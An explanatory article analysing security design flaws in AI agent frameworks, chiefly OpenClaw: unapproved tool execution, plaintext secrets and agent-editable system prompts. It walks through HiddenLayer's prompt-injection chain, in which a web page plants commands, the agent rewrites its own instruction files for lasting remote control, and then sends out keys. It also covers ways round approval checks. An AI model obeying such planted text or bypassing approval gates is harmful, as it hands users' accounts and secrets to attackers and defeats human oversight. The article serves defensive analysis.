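# Security design failures in AI agent frameworks: tools run without approval, plaintext secrets and self-modifiable system prompts

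## What is an agent framework, and what are the three design flaws?

An agent framework is the software around a language model that lets the model act on a computer. A language model alone turns text into probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word). It cannot open a file or send a message, and it keeps nothing from one run to the next. The framework, which some developers call a harness, assembles the model's input, reads its output and carries out any actions the output specifies. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI work this way, as does OpenClaw, a personal assistant that runs on its user's own machine.

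*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with operating systems, which also manage files, processes and network connections on behalf of other programs. Agents acquired these functions within about three years, but most of the protections that operating systems developed around them over five decades have no counterpart inside an agent. Three of the resulting weaknesses, which can affect even routine requests, concern who permits an action, where passwords and keys are stored, and who can edit the agent's standing instructions.

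### From the message to the saved file

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a web page and save the summary.

The framework first builds a prompt, the full text that the model will receive. The prompt begins with the system prompt, the standing instructions that the framework places in the model's input at the start of a session, and also includes descriptions of the available tools and the user's message. In OpenClaw, much of the system prompt comes from ordinary text files in the workspace, the folder where the agent works. OpenClaw's documentation lists separate files for operating instructions, the agent's persona and boundaries, the user's profile, and long-term memory, among others. The framework copies these files into the system prompt on the first turn of each new session.

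Next, the framework sends the prompt to the model to get a response, a step that OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (January 2026) calls inference. The model returns either a reply for the user or a tool call, which is a request for the framework to perform an action. Here it returns a tool call containing the name of a page-fetching tool and the page's address. This call is only text, and the framework has not yet requested the page.

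The framework should check permission at this point, before it runs the tool call. It can run the call immediately, refuse it, or hold it at an approval gate until a person or a separate reviewer allows it. It can also use an allowlist, which is a list of actions that may run without approval. If the framework has none of these checks, it runs whatever call the model outputs.

The framework runs the fetching tool, appends the text of the page to the prompt and queries the model again. The model returns a second tool call, to write the summary to a file. The framework writes the file, adds a note that the write succeeded and queries the model once more. The model then produces a short message for the user, and the loop ends after three queries and two tool calls. In a longer task, the cycle can repeat dozens of times, according to ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works*.

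The two calls use different kinds of tools. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, separate retrieval tools, which collect information, from execution tools, which change something. Guarding only the execution tools still leaves a risk, because fetching a page can bring text written by strangers into the prompt.

Both calls also ran with more authority than they needed. By default, according to Li and colleagues, whatever the model outputs runs with the full authority of the user whose account hosts the agent. Approval prompts can narrow that authority, and so can a sandbox, which uses the operating system or a virtual machine to limit which files and networks a program can reach. Without either, a tool that can save a summary can also overwrite anything the user could. In OpenClaw, the workspace is the agent's only working directory, so by default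 a summary is saved in the same folder as the files that make up the system prompt.

The user never mentioned a secret (a password, API key or token that gives access to a service), and the model does not need to see one to write the summary. But the framework needs a key to reach a commercially hosted model and a token for each mailbox or chat service the user has connected. These must be stored between sessions, often in a configuration file on the same disk. If that file is in plaintext (unencrypted), any program that can read it, including the agent's own file-reading tool, can read the secrets in it.

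### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

The web page might contain a sentence meant for the model rather than for human readers. The framework would append it to the prompt with the rest of the page. Prompt injection is text in a web page, message or file that the model takes as an instruction even though the user did not write it. Kim and colleagues call the injection indirect when an attacker plants the text where an agent will find it, and direct when the attacker can add to the user's own input.

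The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022 and borrows from SQL injection, an old attack on databases. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that the comparison is misleading. In SQL injection, text that a visitor types into a form on a badly built website becomes part of a database command. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the visitor's text, so the database engine never interprets that text as a command.

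A model has no equivalent separation, because the system prompt, the user's message and the fetched page reach it as one stream of tokens, and it computes the next token from all of them. Frameworks label the parts of the stream, and developers train models to give some parts precedence over others. But the labels are also tokens, and the training makes a model more likely to follow that precedence without guaranteeing it. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. An applicant hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may well do so.

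The limits of better training are debatable. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, notes that persistent attackers have consistently got around attempts to mark data as separate from instructions, and conjectures that they always will. David C writes, a little more cautiously, that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated. Even with perfect labels, people often want an agent to follow instructions that it comes across, such as the build steps in a project's documentation. Something would still have to decide which of those instructions to follow.

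So the damage depends heavily on the framework. David C writes that, at worst, an injection lets an attacker do whatever they could do with direct access to the agent's tools, and recommends safeguards outside the model that constrain what the system can do. Even without an attacker, a model that misreads its task can issue the same tool call as a manipulated one, and a check before the tool runs stops both.

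### The three flaws, and why a patch does not remove them

- Tools run without approval: the framework carries out the model's tool calls, including those that change files or run commands, although no person and no separate check has allowed them.
- Plaintext secrets: the framework keeps passwords, keys and tokens in unencrypted files that the agent's own tools can read.
- Self-modifiable system prompts: the agent can write to the files from which the framework builds its system prompt, so that text from one session can become standing instructions in the next.

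A coding bug makes a program behave differently from how its designers intended, and a patch fixes it by restoring the intended behavior. A design flaw is part of the intended behavior, so it remains even if the code implements the design perfectly.

Real incidents often contain some of each. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reviews one in Claude Code. The program required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown domains, but by mistake it let a common network-testing command run without approval. A malicious instruction hidden in a code file could therefore make the agent send API keys from a plaintext file to another machine. Removing that command from the allowlist closes this route, but the agent still reads untrusted files, can still read the keys stored near them, and still depends on someone having foreseen every command that could send data out.

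Operating systems had this problem long before agents did. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), written for the US Air Force, found that the designers of commercial operating systems had assumed a benign environment. Their controls could contain accidents and errors but could not stop a malicious user. Li and colleagues make nearly the same criticism of agent frameworks, which treat the model as a cooperative component. Anderson concluded that systems of the time whose original design lacked security had little chance of acquiring it by retrofit, and that local patches could not compensate.

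### Older principles as yardsticks

The standard list of design principles comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They offered eight principles, more as warnings than as absolute rules, so a violation is a sign of potential trouble and a reason to look closely. Three of the eight apply directly to agents.

Least privilege is the principle that a program should have only the access its current task needs. Android applies it by stopping one app from directly reading another's files. The principle is partly meant to contain malice, but Saltzer and Schroeder put limiting the damage from accidents and errors first. For the web-page errand, least privilege would mean permission to read one address and create one file. An Android developer knows what the app is for and can list its permissions in advance. It is harder to grant an agent exactly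 the permissions it needs, because its task is given in a sentence and may change halfway through.

Fail-safe defaults means that a system denies access unless someone has explicitly permitted it. For example, a firewall can block every incoming connection except those its owner has listed. This makes omissions safer and easier to notice. If someone leaves a legitimate action off a list of permitted actions, it fails and a user soon complains, whereas a dangerous action left off a list of forbidden ones succeeds, possibly for years, without anyone noticing.

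Complete mediation requires checking authority on every access to every object. A bank's website does this by verifying the login on each page request. If it checked only at the front page, anyone who knew the address of an inner page could get in. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of systems that remember the result of an earlier check, since the authority may have changed since then. In tests on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, Li and colleagues found access checks in individual tools rather than around the whole process, so a file write that the file tool refused could go through the command line.

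The reference monitor turns complete mediation into a component that engineers can build and inspect. It checks every reference a program makes to data, a device or another program against a list of authorised references. To meet Anderson's criteria, it must be tamper-proof, run every time, and be small enough to analyse and test completely. A familiar example is the part of an operating system that checks file permissions when a program tries to open a document. Anderson described a Honeywell computer of the period that fell short. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but suspended that check whenever the operating system acted on the program's behalf. The operating system itself could not serve as the monitor because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify. Li and colleagues have since audited agent defences by the same criteria.

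A permission check can run every time and still approve the wrong thing if it is based only on who is making the request. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler, the program that translates source code into runnable form, had permission to write in its home directory to store usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

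The code that saved the debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong when someone later gave the compiler the extra permission. Hardy concluded that the compiler was acting for two parties and could not keep their authority separate. A program that uses one party's authority to carry out another party's request is called a confused deputy. Web browsers have had the same problem when a page on one site made the browser send a request to a second site, and the browser attached the user's login for that second site.

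Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies a file and authorises its use. The compiler would hold one for the statistics file and receive another from the user for the debugging output. This works because the compiler's programmers know which purpose each write serves. When an agent has just read a stranger's web page, nobody can be sure which purpose its tool call serves, because both the page and the user's request have shaped it. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, and passes on a rule from a public discussion that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party.

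W^X, short for "write xor execute", is the rule that nothing may be modifiable while it is being executed. Theo de Raadt (2003), in *recent security changes in openbsd*, explained it as a defence for the OpenBSD operating system. Many attacks at the time relied on memory that an attacker could fill with instructions and then make the processor run. OpenBSD's developers aimed to ensure that no page of memory was both writeable and executable. When someone opens a malicious picture on a system with this protection, the picture's bytes go into memory that the processor will not run as code.

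A system prompt is the closest thing an agent has to running code, so letting an agent rewrite its own prompt files breaks the equivalent of the rule that memory should not be both writable and executable. The parallel is not exact, because a processor can block execution of a page of memory, while any text in a model's input may steer the model, wherever the text came from. Locking the prompt files would keep an injected instruction from becoming permanent, but it would not change the instruction's effect in the current session.

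W^X is also some evidence against Anderson's bleak view of retrofits. OpenBSD was an established system when its developers added the rule, and they had to move parts of every program into separate regions of memory to make it work. When asked how this would affect installing and running software, de Raadt replied that the change was invisible. Only the text editor Emacs had needed a workaround.

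## How did the three flaws combine in OpenClaw?

OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent framework that takes requests through messaging apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. A user might have it clear an inbox, check in for a flight or watch for emails from a child's school. A program called the gateway, which runs continuously on the user's machine, connects these apps to the model and its tools.

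The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published the first version of OpenClaw on 24 November 2025 under the name Warelay. He later renamed it Clawdbot, then Moltbot after trademark complaints from Anthropic, and finally OpenClaw on 30 January 2026. By early February more than 100,000 people had starred (bookmarked) it on the code-hosting site GitHub, and by 2 March 247,000 had. OpenClaw's maintainers count 106 releases in its first 230 days, so users who didn't update soon fell far behind.

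Steinberger joined OpenAI in February, and in July the project moved to the OpenClaw Foundation, a US non-profit with paid staff. According to OpenClaw's announcement of the foundation, Steinberger still makes the technical decisions, the University of Michigan is the largest donor and OpenAI is another major one. The announcement also reports 4.5 million new "claws" a week but does not define a claw, so that figure is a poor guide to how many people use the software. By late August, TechSpot was describing a smaller, more committed group of users, since rivals had built the same features into their own products.

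### HiddenLayer's demonstration

On 3 February 2026, four researchers at HiddenLayer, a company that sells security products for AI systems, published an attack they had built against OpenClaw. The attack in *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw* (McCauley, Schulz and colleagues, 2026) starts with an ordinary request. A user asks the agent to summarise a web page in which the researchers have planted instructions.

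The model treated the planted text as an instruction and returned a tool call to run a command the researchers had chosen. OpenClaw ran the command immediately, without requiring approval or using a sandbox to limit what it could reach, so the researchers could already do almost anything on that computer that its user could.

The researchers used this access to add instructions to a file in the workspace. OpenClaw copied that file into the system prompt at the start of every session and, by default, had the model carry out any tasks listed there every 30 minutes. The instructions therefore outlasted the conversation in which they arrived. They told the model to keep checking the researchers' server for new tasks, which gave the researchers lasting remote control of the assistant.

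One of those tasks exposed the user's secrets. OpenClaw kept the keys for model providers and the tokens for messaging apps in a plaintext file. At a later check, the agent sent the file's contents to the researchers, although the user had only asked for a summary.

Requiring approval would have stopped this attack at the first command, provided that the person reviewing it noticed that summarising a page does not require running a command. A sandbox would have let the command run but blocked its access to most of the disk, including the keys if they were stored outside the sandbox. Locking the instruction files against both commands and the agent's file-writing tool would have prevented the next step, since the planted text would have stopped affecting the agent when the session ended. Moving the keys out of readable files would have prevented only the last step, and the researchers would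 still have controlled an agent with access to the user's accounts.

Running commands without approval was the most damaging of the three flaws. McCauley and colleagues note that it would have let them take any malicious action immediately, and that they used the instruction file to show a further weakness. Because the system prompt was editable, an attacker who got a single command through could still be giving the agent orders a week later. The attacker could also steal keys from the plaintext file. A stolen key works from another computer and keeps working after the user has deleted the agent, until someone revokes it.

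An editable file can also change an agent's behavior without any command being run. In a smaller test, the researchers got the model to alter its memory file, and it then wrote only in capital letters in every chat. An approval gate that covered commands but not file edits could have missed this.

The demonstration shows that the path existed, but not how often an attacker would complete it. McCauley and colleagues report no success rate, and models differ in how readily they follow planted instructions.

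### The model as gatekeeper

McCauley and colleagues criticize OpenClaw most sharply for leaving nearly every access decision to the model, which underlay the whole chain. For example, the agent was supposed to stay inside its workspace unless the user explicitly asked otherwise, but this rule was only a sentence in the system prompt, and no code enforced it. A reference monitor has to be tamper-proof, and a model can't meet that requirement if it decides on access while reading a stranger's web page, because the page can change the decision.

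To defend against planted text, OpenClaw labelled certain outside content, including fetched pages and Gmail messages, as untrusted, but the researchers easily got past the labels. They also found that a stronger filter would be hard to add, because OpenClaw called the model from several parts of its code and had no single point that all the traffic passed through. The tools were also difficult to control, because many were variants of one general command-running tool, with no firm boundary between harmless and dangerous ones.

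HiddenLayer's suggested repairs include narrow tools with fixed purposes, user approval before tool calls, and instruction files that the agent cannot change by itself. HiddenLayer also recommends a classifier, a separate model trained to spot prompt injection, which is the kind of product it sells. The classifier is the least dependable of these repairs because an attacker can try to fool it too. The others can limit the damage even after an injection succeeds.

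During setup, OpenClaw warned new users that the system was insecure but left the risky defaults on. Those defaults were deliberate, but a coding bug made the setting that controls web fetching appear to be off when it was on.

### Gateways on the open internet

By default, an OpenClaw gateway accepts connections only from its own machine. But McCauley and colleagues used Shodan, a search engine for connected devices, to find over 17,000 gateways that anyone on the internet could reach. They estimated the age of each installation from the files in its web interface, and about a third predated the patch for a serious flaw disclosed by the security company Ethiack. The flaw let an attacker run commands on a user's machine if the user visited a malicious page. OpenClaw's developers had fixed it quickly, but users who had not updated were still vulnerable.

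Gateways require a login by default, so a reachable gateway is not necessarily compromised. However, the researcher Jamieson O'Reilly found a bug in earlier versions that let some outside traffic pass as local and skip the login.

In March, a centre under China's Ministry of Public Security put the number of OpenClaw "internet assets" reachable worldwide at more than 200,000, about 23,000 of them in China (Zhao, 2026, *China's cybersecurity agency issues warning on AI agent OpenClaw*). That is much higher than HiddenLayer's count, but the two organisations may have counted different things, so the figures do not give a growth rate. The centre also said in its alert that remote access needs no authentication, which contradicts both HiddenLayer's account and OpenClaw's documentation. Old versions or careless installations might explain the difference.

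Exposure of this kind gives attackers another way in, but HiddenLayer's attack chain did not depend on it. The planted text reached the model because the user asked for the page, and a gateway unreachable from the internet would still have fetched it.

### The project's answer

OpenClaw's *Security trust model* assumes that each gateway serves one trusted operator or, in the current wording, a team whose members trust one another. It says people who do not trust one another should run separate gateways, preferably on separate machines or under separate user accounts. Anyone who can message an agent with tools shares that agent's authority, and the maintainers treat anyone who can edit the gateway's settings as a trusted operator.

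Based on these assumptions, they list the kinds of findings they close without action, including prompt injection that does not get past a policy, a login or a sandbox. They also describe running commands without approval by default as "intentional UX" (user experience) and "not a vulnerability by itself".

There is a reasonable case for this. A vulnerability report normally shows that software allows something it was meant to prevent, such as letting someone in without a password. If an operator has chosen to let an agent run any command, then running one is intended behaviour, as it is in a terminal window. A strict definition also saves maintainers' time. Steinberger writes on OpenClaw's blog that the project arrived at a weird moment for open-source security. In January the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, had ended their reward programme for bug reports because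 they were receiving so many technical-sounding reports.

OpenClaw's maintainers acknowledge the danger. They write in its security guide that prompt injection "is not solved" and that rules in a system prompt are only soft guidance. They say hard enforcement has to come from tool policy, approvals, sandboxing and allowlists of who may contact the agent. This is close to HiddenLayer's criticism, but HiddenLayer and the maintainers disagree over whether those protections should be on by default.

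The maintainers do act when a model crosses a boundary they have set. One advisory in OSV (2026), a public database of vulnerabilities in open-source software, concerns an agent's ability to change its gateway's saved settings. Only the owner could reach the vulnerable feature, but the maintainers still rated the problem "high" because the model "is not a trusted principal". In April they replaced a list of forbidden changes with a short list of permitted ones, which is the fail-safe default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended.

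### An installation that nobody has adjusted

This position is harder to defend for a user who installs OpenClaw and never changes a setting. In OpenClaw's *Security*, the maintainers call the defaults "conservative" and tell users who keep them that they are "in good shape". This is mostly fair when it comes to keeping strangers out. On an ordinary computer, other machines can't connect to the gateway. On most chat services, an unknown sender gets a pairing code, which the owner must approve before the agent will respond, and the agent takes part only in group chats on an allowlist.

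But if this user asks for a summary of a web page, the checks on senders do not apply, because the page's author never sent the agent a message. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* acknowledges that anything the agent reads can carry hostile instructions, even if only its owner can message it. If the model obeys such an instruction, the default policy allows the command, and it runs with no approval prompt and no sandbox. The default installation has no boundary at that point for the injection to cross, so under the project's rules the central path of HiddenLayer's demonstration is not a vulnerability.

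Under this rule, the fewer protections a user switches on, the fewer ways an injection can count as a vulnerability. The rule may be a sensible way to sort bug reports, but having no vulnerabilities under it is weak evidence that an installation is safe.

Users can switch the protections on. The security guide includes a stricter configuration that blocks commands and denies the agent its file tools, and the maintainers say it takes 60 seconds to set up. But it also removes much of what people install OpenClaw to do, and users have to know enough to want it. The researcher Shea-Blymyer told Fortune (2026) that OpenClaw's developers were trying to keep users alert, but that most average users were unlikely to fully understand the issues. Shadow, one of the project's maintainers, warned on Discord that OpenClaw was far too dangerous for anyone who could not run a command line. That warning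 seems hard to reconcile with the assurance that the defaults leave people in good shape.

HiddenLayer's particular web page might well fail today. OpenClaw now strips outside content of text that imitates some models' internal markers, and the maintainers advise using the newest and strongest models, which are harder to steer. These measures make the model less likely to obey a planted instruction, but if it does obey, they do not stop the command from running.

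### China's restrictions on official use

Chinese authorities judged much the same defaults more harshly. *China restricts OpenClaw AI on government devices amid security concerns* (The Online Citizen, 2026) reports that in early February the National Vulnerability Database, which the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology administers, warned that badly configured installations could lead to cyberattacks and data breaches. On 10 March the national computer emergency response team went further and called the default security configuration itself "extremely fragile", according to *China warns of security risks in popular AI agent OpenClaw* (Jiang, 2026). The team described a case that, like HiddenLayer's demonstration, begins with hidden instructions in a web page and ends with the agent exposing keys from the user's device.

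In the days before 11 March, notices warned Chinese government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks, against installing OpenClaw on office devices, according to a Bloomberg report carried in The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026). Some notices barred employees from installing it on office computers, or on personal phones that used the company's network, while others only required prior approval. One person told Bloomberg that a ban extended to the families of military personnel. The report relies entirely on anonymous sources, and Reuters, which ran a story under the same headline, could not immediately verify it (Parashuraman, 2026).

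The software also had support in China. In early March, nearly a thousand people had reportedly queued at Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen to have engineers install it for free, and local governments in Shenzhen and Wuxi were offering subsidies to companies that built on it. Bloomberg also connected the notices to Beijing's long-standing concern about control of data and powerful new technology. The notices are evidence that officials thought the risk too high for state computers, but they don't add any technical test results to HiddenLayer's.

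The Ministry of Public Security's alert, published on 13 March, told users to keep gateways off the public internet and to let agents run only commands on an allowlist, which would reverse OpenClaw's default. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner separately warned about OpenClaw and similar tools on 16 March, according to Clifford Chance's *Tech Policy Unit Horizon Scanner* (2026).

### How reviewers received version 2.0

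The foundation released OpenClaw 2.0 on 30 August 2026. It was the project's largest update so far, with work from 933 contributors and roughly half of all the code changes the project had ever merged. The team set out to simplify installation and rebuild the browser app, and most of the announcement is about ease of use.

The release also improved security. TechSpot lists masked credential entry, which keeps credentials out of the chat history and the model's input, and an optional connection to the password manager 1Password. One-time approvals now expire if an automated task changes its behaviour. Pogorelec (2026), in *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*, reports that setup now stops network installations that would expose OpenClaw without a login. That should reduce the number of unprotected gateways on the internet, at least among new installations.

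The release changed less about the defaults that mattered most in HiddenLayer's attack chain. TechSpot notes that sandboxing is still off unless the user enables it. Brandon Vigliarolo criticized the same default in a review for The Register and added that OpenClaw does not encrypt the values in its new secret store on disk. Vigliarolo concluded that the release made OpenClaw easier for more people to install but did not make it secure by default.

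That objection is fair, because easier installation changes who the users are. Setup now searches the computer for the user's existing AI accounts and keys, and leaves most configuration until after the first conversation. People who could not have installed earlier versions can now have a working agent in minutes, and they are probably the least likely to look for the sandbox setting.

Version 2.0 also loosened the assumption of one trusted operator, because its shared cloud sessions let several people follow or direct the same agent, with different levels of permission. Pogorelec reports that the project says plainly that these permissions are not a security boundary. According to the trust model, an agent running outside a sandbox can by default read the transcripts of every session on its gateway, including those of other users. If one member of a team asks such an agent to read a malicious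 page, a successful injection could therefore reach the whole team's conversations, even if every member is trustworthy.

Steinberger's general reply to critics, on the project's blog, is that nothing able to run tools, hold credentials and install plugins "is safe by default". This is probably true, but some defaults allow much less damage than others. NanoClaw, an alternative to OpenClaw, runs its agents inside containers (isolated environments with limited access to the rest of the machine). In its coverage of the release, VentureBeat compared the two and suggested that NanoClaw might suit organisations that want a narrower security boundary.

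## Why do agents run tools without asking?

An agent framework with an approval gate also needs a rule for when to use it. Asking the user before every tool call would make long tasks very tedious, but never asking would leave every decision to the model. OpenClaw has had an approval gate for commands since at least January 2026, but under its current defaults ordinary commands run without going through it.

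### From a tool call to a decision

Suppose a user asks OpenClaw to find every note that mentions the dentist. The model returns a call to exec, the general tool for running commands, containing a search command. OpenClaw first determines where the command would run. This can be a sandbox, the machine that hosts the gateway, or a node, another device the user has paired with the gateway. OpenClaw then checks the command against the policy for that location and runs it, refuses it or holds it for approval.

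OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, in its November 2026 version, describes five modes for commands that run on the host, meaning the gateway's machine or a node:

- **deny:** OpenClaw refuses every command.
- **allowlist:** OpenClaw runs commands that match the allowlist and refuses the rest without asking.
- **ask:** OpenClaw runs commands that match the allowlist and asks the user about the rest.
- **auto:** OpenClaw runs commands that match the allowlist and sends most others to an automatic reviewer, which can allow a single run, refuse and give the agent a reason, or pass the question to the user.
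- **full:** OpenClaw runs commands without consulting the allowlist or asking anyone.

The table shows how these modes handle four ordinary requests when there is no sandbox, the user has put only a text-search program on the allowlist, and every other setting is at its default.

| Request | deny | allowlist | ask | auto | full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find notes that mention the dentist (search program, on the allowlist) | Refuse | Run | Run | Run | Run |
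| Shrink a photo (image program, not on the allowlist) | Refuse | Refuse | Ask the user | Reviewer runs it, refuses it or asks the user | Run |
| Shrink a photo at 3 a.m., when nobody answers | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Reviewer runs it or refuses it; refuse if it needs the user | Run |
| Save a summary with the file-writing tool (no command involved) | Run | Run | Run | Run | Run |

The 3 a.m. photo depends on OpenClaw's fallback rule, which refuses a command if OpenClaw cannot reach anyone to ask or the question times out, unless the user has chosen otherwise. This fail-safe default can stop an overnight job at the first unlisted command and leave it unfinished in the morning. Fallbacks are also easy to get wrong in code. According to GCVE's *CVE-2026-42423* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, a timed-out question in versions before 2026.4.8 could let through some commands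 that needed explicit approval.

The file-writing request runs in every column because the modes cover only commands. A separate setting, the tool policy, determines which tools the agent has. Choosing deny therefore doesn't stop the agent from changing files with the file tool. OpenClaw's *Exec tool* warns that turning off the file-writing tools does not make exec read-only, because commands can create, edit and delete files too. A user who wants a read-only agent has to restrict both exec and the file-writing tools.

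OpenClaw also has two layers of command policy, one in its general configuration and one stored on the machine that would run the command. The stricter layer normally applies, so a laptop's policy can require approval even if the general configuration does not. The model can attach a request for approval to a call, which can only make the policy stricter. But if the user has turned off approval prompts, OpenClaw ignores that request for calls that began in a chat app.

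### Tying an approval to what actually runs

If a user approves a script that renames photos, and another program changes the script a second later, before it runs, the agent will run a script nobody has read. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Any approval step that waits for a person is prone to it, because people take a while to answer.

OpenClaw addresses this by tying each approval to the details of the command. For a command on a node, it records the exact arguments, the folder it will run in and, where relevant, the program's location and the surrounding settings. For a command on the gateway's machine, it identifies each program before the review and checks it again before launch. If a different program has replaced the approved one, OpenClaw refuses to run it.

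Scripts need a further check because a script can change while the program that runs it stays the same. OpenClaw tries to identify the script file and refuses to run it if its contents have changed since approval. If OpenClaw cannot identify exactly one file, it does not let an approval authorize the command. The developers describe this check as best-effort because a script can load other files once it starts, and the check does not follow all of them.

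Approval has to be tied to the command that the framework executes. According to GCVE's *CVE-2026-26325*, OpenClaw could check one command and run another in some setups before version 2026.2.14.

Permanent approvals raise a related problem because they cover future runs. When a user picks "Always allow here" for a command, OpenClaw saves an allowlist entry for the same program with the same arguments in the same folder. Entries it generated before version 2026.8.1 did not include the folder, and OpenClaw now deactivates them when the user upgrades. This is inconvenient, but an approval given for a scratch folder should probably not carry over to a folder of tax records.

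Some permanent approvals are much broader. When OpenClaw uses Codex to run an agent, the user can permanently allow a tool on an external server connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to tools. The approval lets that agent call that tool on that server with any arguments. If the tool publishes web pages, permanently allowing it when the agent publishes a harmless page also approves every later page, whatever its text.

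An approval gate also has to keep the agent from approving its own requests. An agent that can see the screen and move the mouse could click the approval button itself. On macOS, OpenClaw hides its approval panels from the agent's screenshots and blocks the agent's native mouse and keyboard input while a request is waiting. These guards do not cover browser automation or other automation software on the same machine, and the developers call them hardening rather than an isolation boundary. The gate therefore does not yet meet Anderson's criteria for a reference monitor, because the agent may still be able to bypass it.

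### How OpenClaw's default changed during 2026

According to the November documentation, commands on the host run by default without having to match an allowlist and without an approval prompt. The default for a sandbox is deny, which probably stops a sandboxed agent from running commands on the host rather than from running them inside the sandbox. An undated OpenClaw design note supports that reading, since it says sandboxed commands run without a check against the command policy. Sandboxing is off by default, so an unmodified installation gets the permissive host setting.

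The same design note shows that the developers had planned much stricter defaults, with commands running in a sandbox and the host refusing to run them. A version of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* (2026) dated 18 January already described the gate and said it would refuse commands when nobody could answer.

An early 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Exec tool* listed fairly careful defaults for the host, which were to run commands on the allowlist and ask about everything else. But OpenClaw applied those rules only to commands addressed to the host, and by default it addressed commands to the sandbox. Sandboxing was also off by default, so in an ordinary installation the commands ran directly on the user's machine without approval.

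This explains most of the conflict between two early descriptions of OpenClaw. In January, the software-security company Snyk wrote in *Your Clawdbot (OpenClaw) AI Assistant Has Shell Access and One Prompt Injection* (2026) that by default the agent "will prompt for confirmation and require approval". On 3 February, McCauley and colleagues wrote that OpenClaw "never requests user approval when running tools".

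McCauley and colleagues were right about commands on an ordinary installation. According to a revision of OpenClaw's security guide, commands needed no approval with sandboxing off unless the user had set it up, so "never" was too strong.

Snyk's statement fits the listed defaults better than it fits the behaviour, but it concerned email rather than commands. Snyk researcher Luca Beurer-Kellner had emailed a test agent from an unfamiliar address, posing as its owner and asking about a configuration file. The agent asked Beurer-Kellner whether to reply. It is unclear whether OpenClaw's code forced that question or the model happened to produce it. Only code that forced the question would count as an approval gate, since the model might not produce it every time.

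The setting's name could mislead specialists too. GitLab's advisory on a separate flaw, fixed in version 2026.2.14, lists the sandbox as the default place for commands to run. The setting did default to the sandbox, but most machines had no sandbox.

The mismatch probably lasted until at least late February, because a modified copy of OpenClaw numbered 2026.2.25 still has the old warning in its documentation. OpenClaw's developers then changed the code to refuse a command if the user had explicitly asked for a sandbox and none was running. Otherwise, OpenClaw sent commands openly to the host, where the allowlist and prompts applied. The developers also had to turn off approvals in some automated tests so that the test commands could finish, which suggests that the approval gate was now working.

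So for a short time, probably in March, an installation with default settings should have asked for approval before running an unlisted command. The next version of OpenClaw's *Exec tool* describes that combination, in which commands go to the host if there is no sandbox, and the host asks for approval before running any that aren't on the allowlist.

The developers then reversed it in version 2026.4.2, released in early April. According to the release notes, OpenClaw now runs host commands in "YOLO mode" ("you only live once") by default, with no allowlist and no prompts. A copy of OpenClaw's *Exec tool* from that month lists this as the default for both the gateway's machine and nodes. *Exec approvals*, also from April, lists an equally permissive fallback, under which a command could run if nobody was available to approve it.

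The fallback had become stricter again by June, when OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* described the current five modes and listed refusal as the fallback for users who had not chosen one. This helps users who turn prompts on, but it rarely matters for everyone else, because the fallback applies when a prompt goes unanswered and OpenClaw seldom prompts them.

The February and April defaults look alike to a user but have different causes. In February, a confusing interaction between two settings kept the prompts from appearing, and the developers fixed it. In April, they removed the prompts on purpose. McCauley and colleagues had published their criticism two months earlier, so the present default is hard to explain as an oversight.

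### How three coding agents compare

Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI also let users choose how often to approve actions, but their defaults are more cautious. In its default mode, Claude Code asks before most actions that change something. Another mode accepts file edits without asking, and a third, bypassPermissions, skips the prompts. Gemini CLI had a similar range of modes in 2025, including one, also called YOLO, that accepted every action.

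In 2025, Codex CLI had one setting for when to ask the user for approval and another for how much the sandbox let a command access, from read-only access to full access to the machine. Separating them is useful because a user can safely answer fewer approval requests when the sandbox keeps commands inside one project folder, but needs to read each request carefully when there is no sandbox.

A tool that normally asks for approval may not ask when another product runs it. OpenClaw can use Claude Code to run an agent. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, in May 2026 it started Claude Code in bypassPermissions mode whenever OpenClaw's own policy was set to no prompts, which was the default. The same person could therefore see approval prompts when using Claude Code in a terminal but none when using it through OpenClaw. By November, OpenClaw started Claude Code in its normal mode but still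 applied its own command policy to Claude Code's permission requests. Under the default policy, OpenClaw still generally approves those requests.

OpenClaw is stricter than Claude Code when a sandbox is missing. It refuses a command explicitly addressed to a sandbox that is not running. If Claude Code's sandbox cannot start, for example because the computer lacks a required program, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it, according to Anthropic's documentation. An administrator can change a setting to make it stop instead. Claude Code's default behavior is less dangerous if its approval prompts are still on, but a user who had turned them off because of the sandbox would have neither protection.

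### Checks that cover one tool and miss another

*Ring-0 by Default*, published in October 2026, tests whether boundaries like those in the documentation hold. Li and colleagues first looked in agents for counterparts to 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks, such as file permissions and limits on memory use. They judged that 11 had carried over intact and 65 were missing. For some of the others, the function was present, but its protection depended on the model or on a check that another route bypassed.

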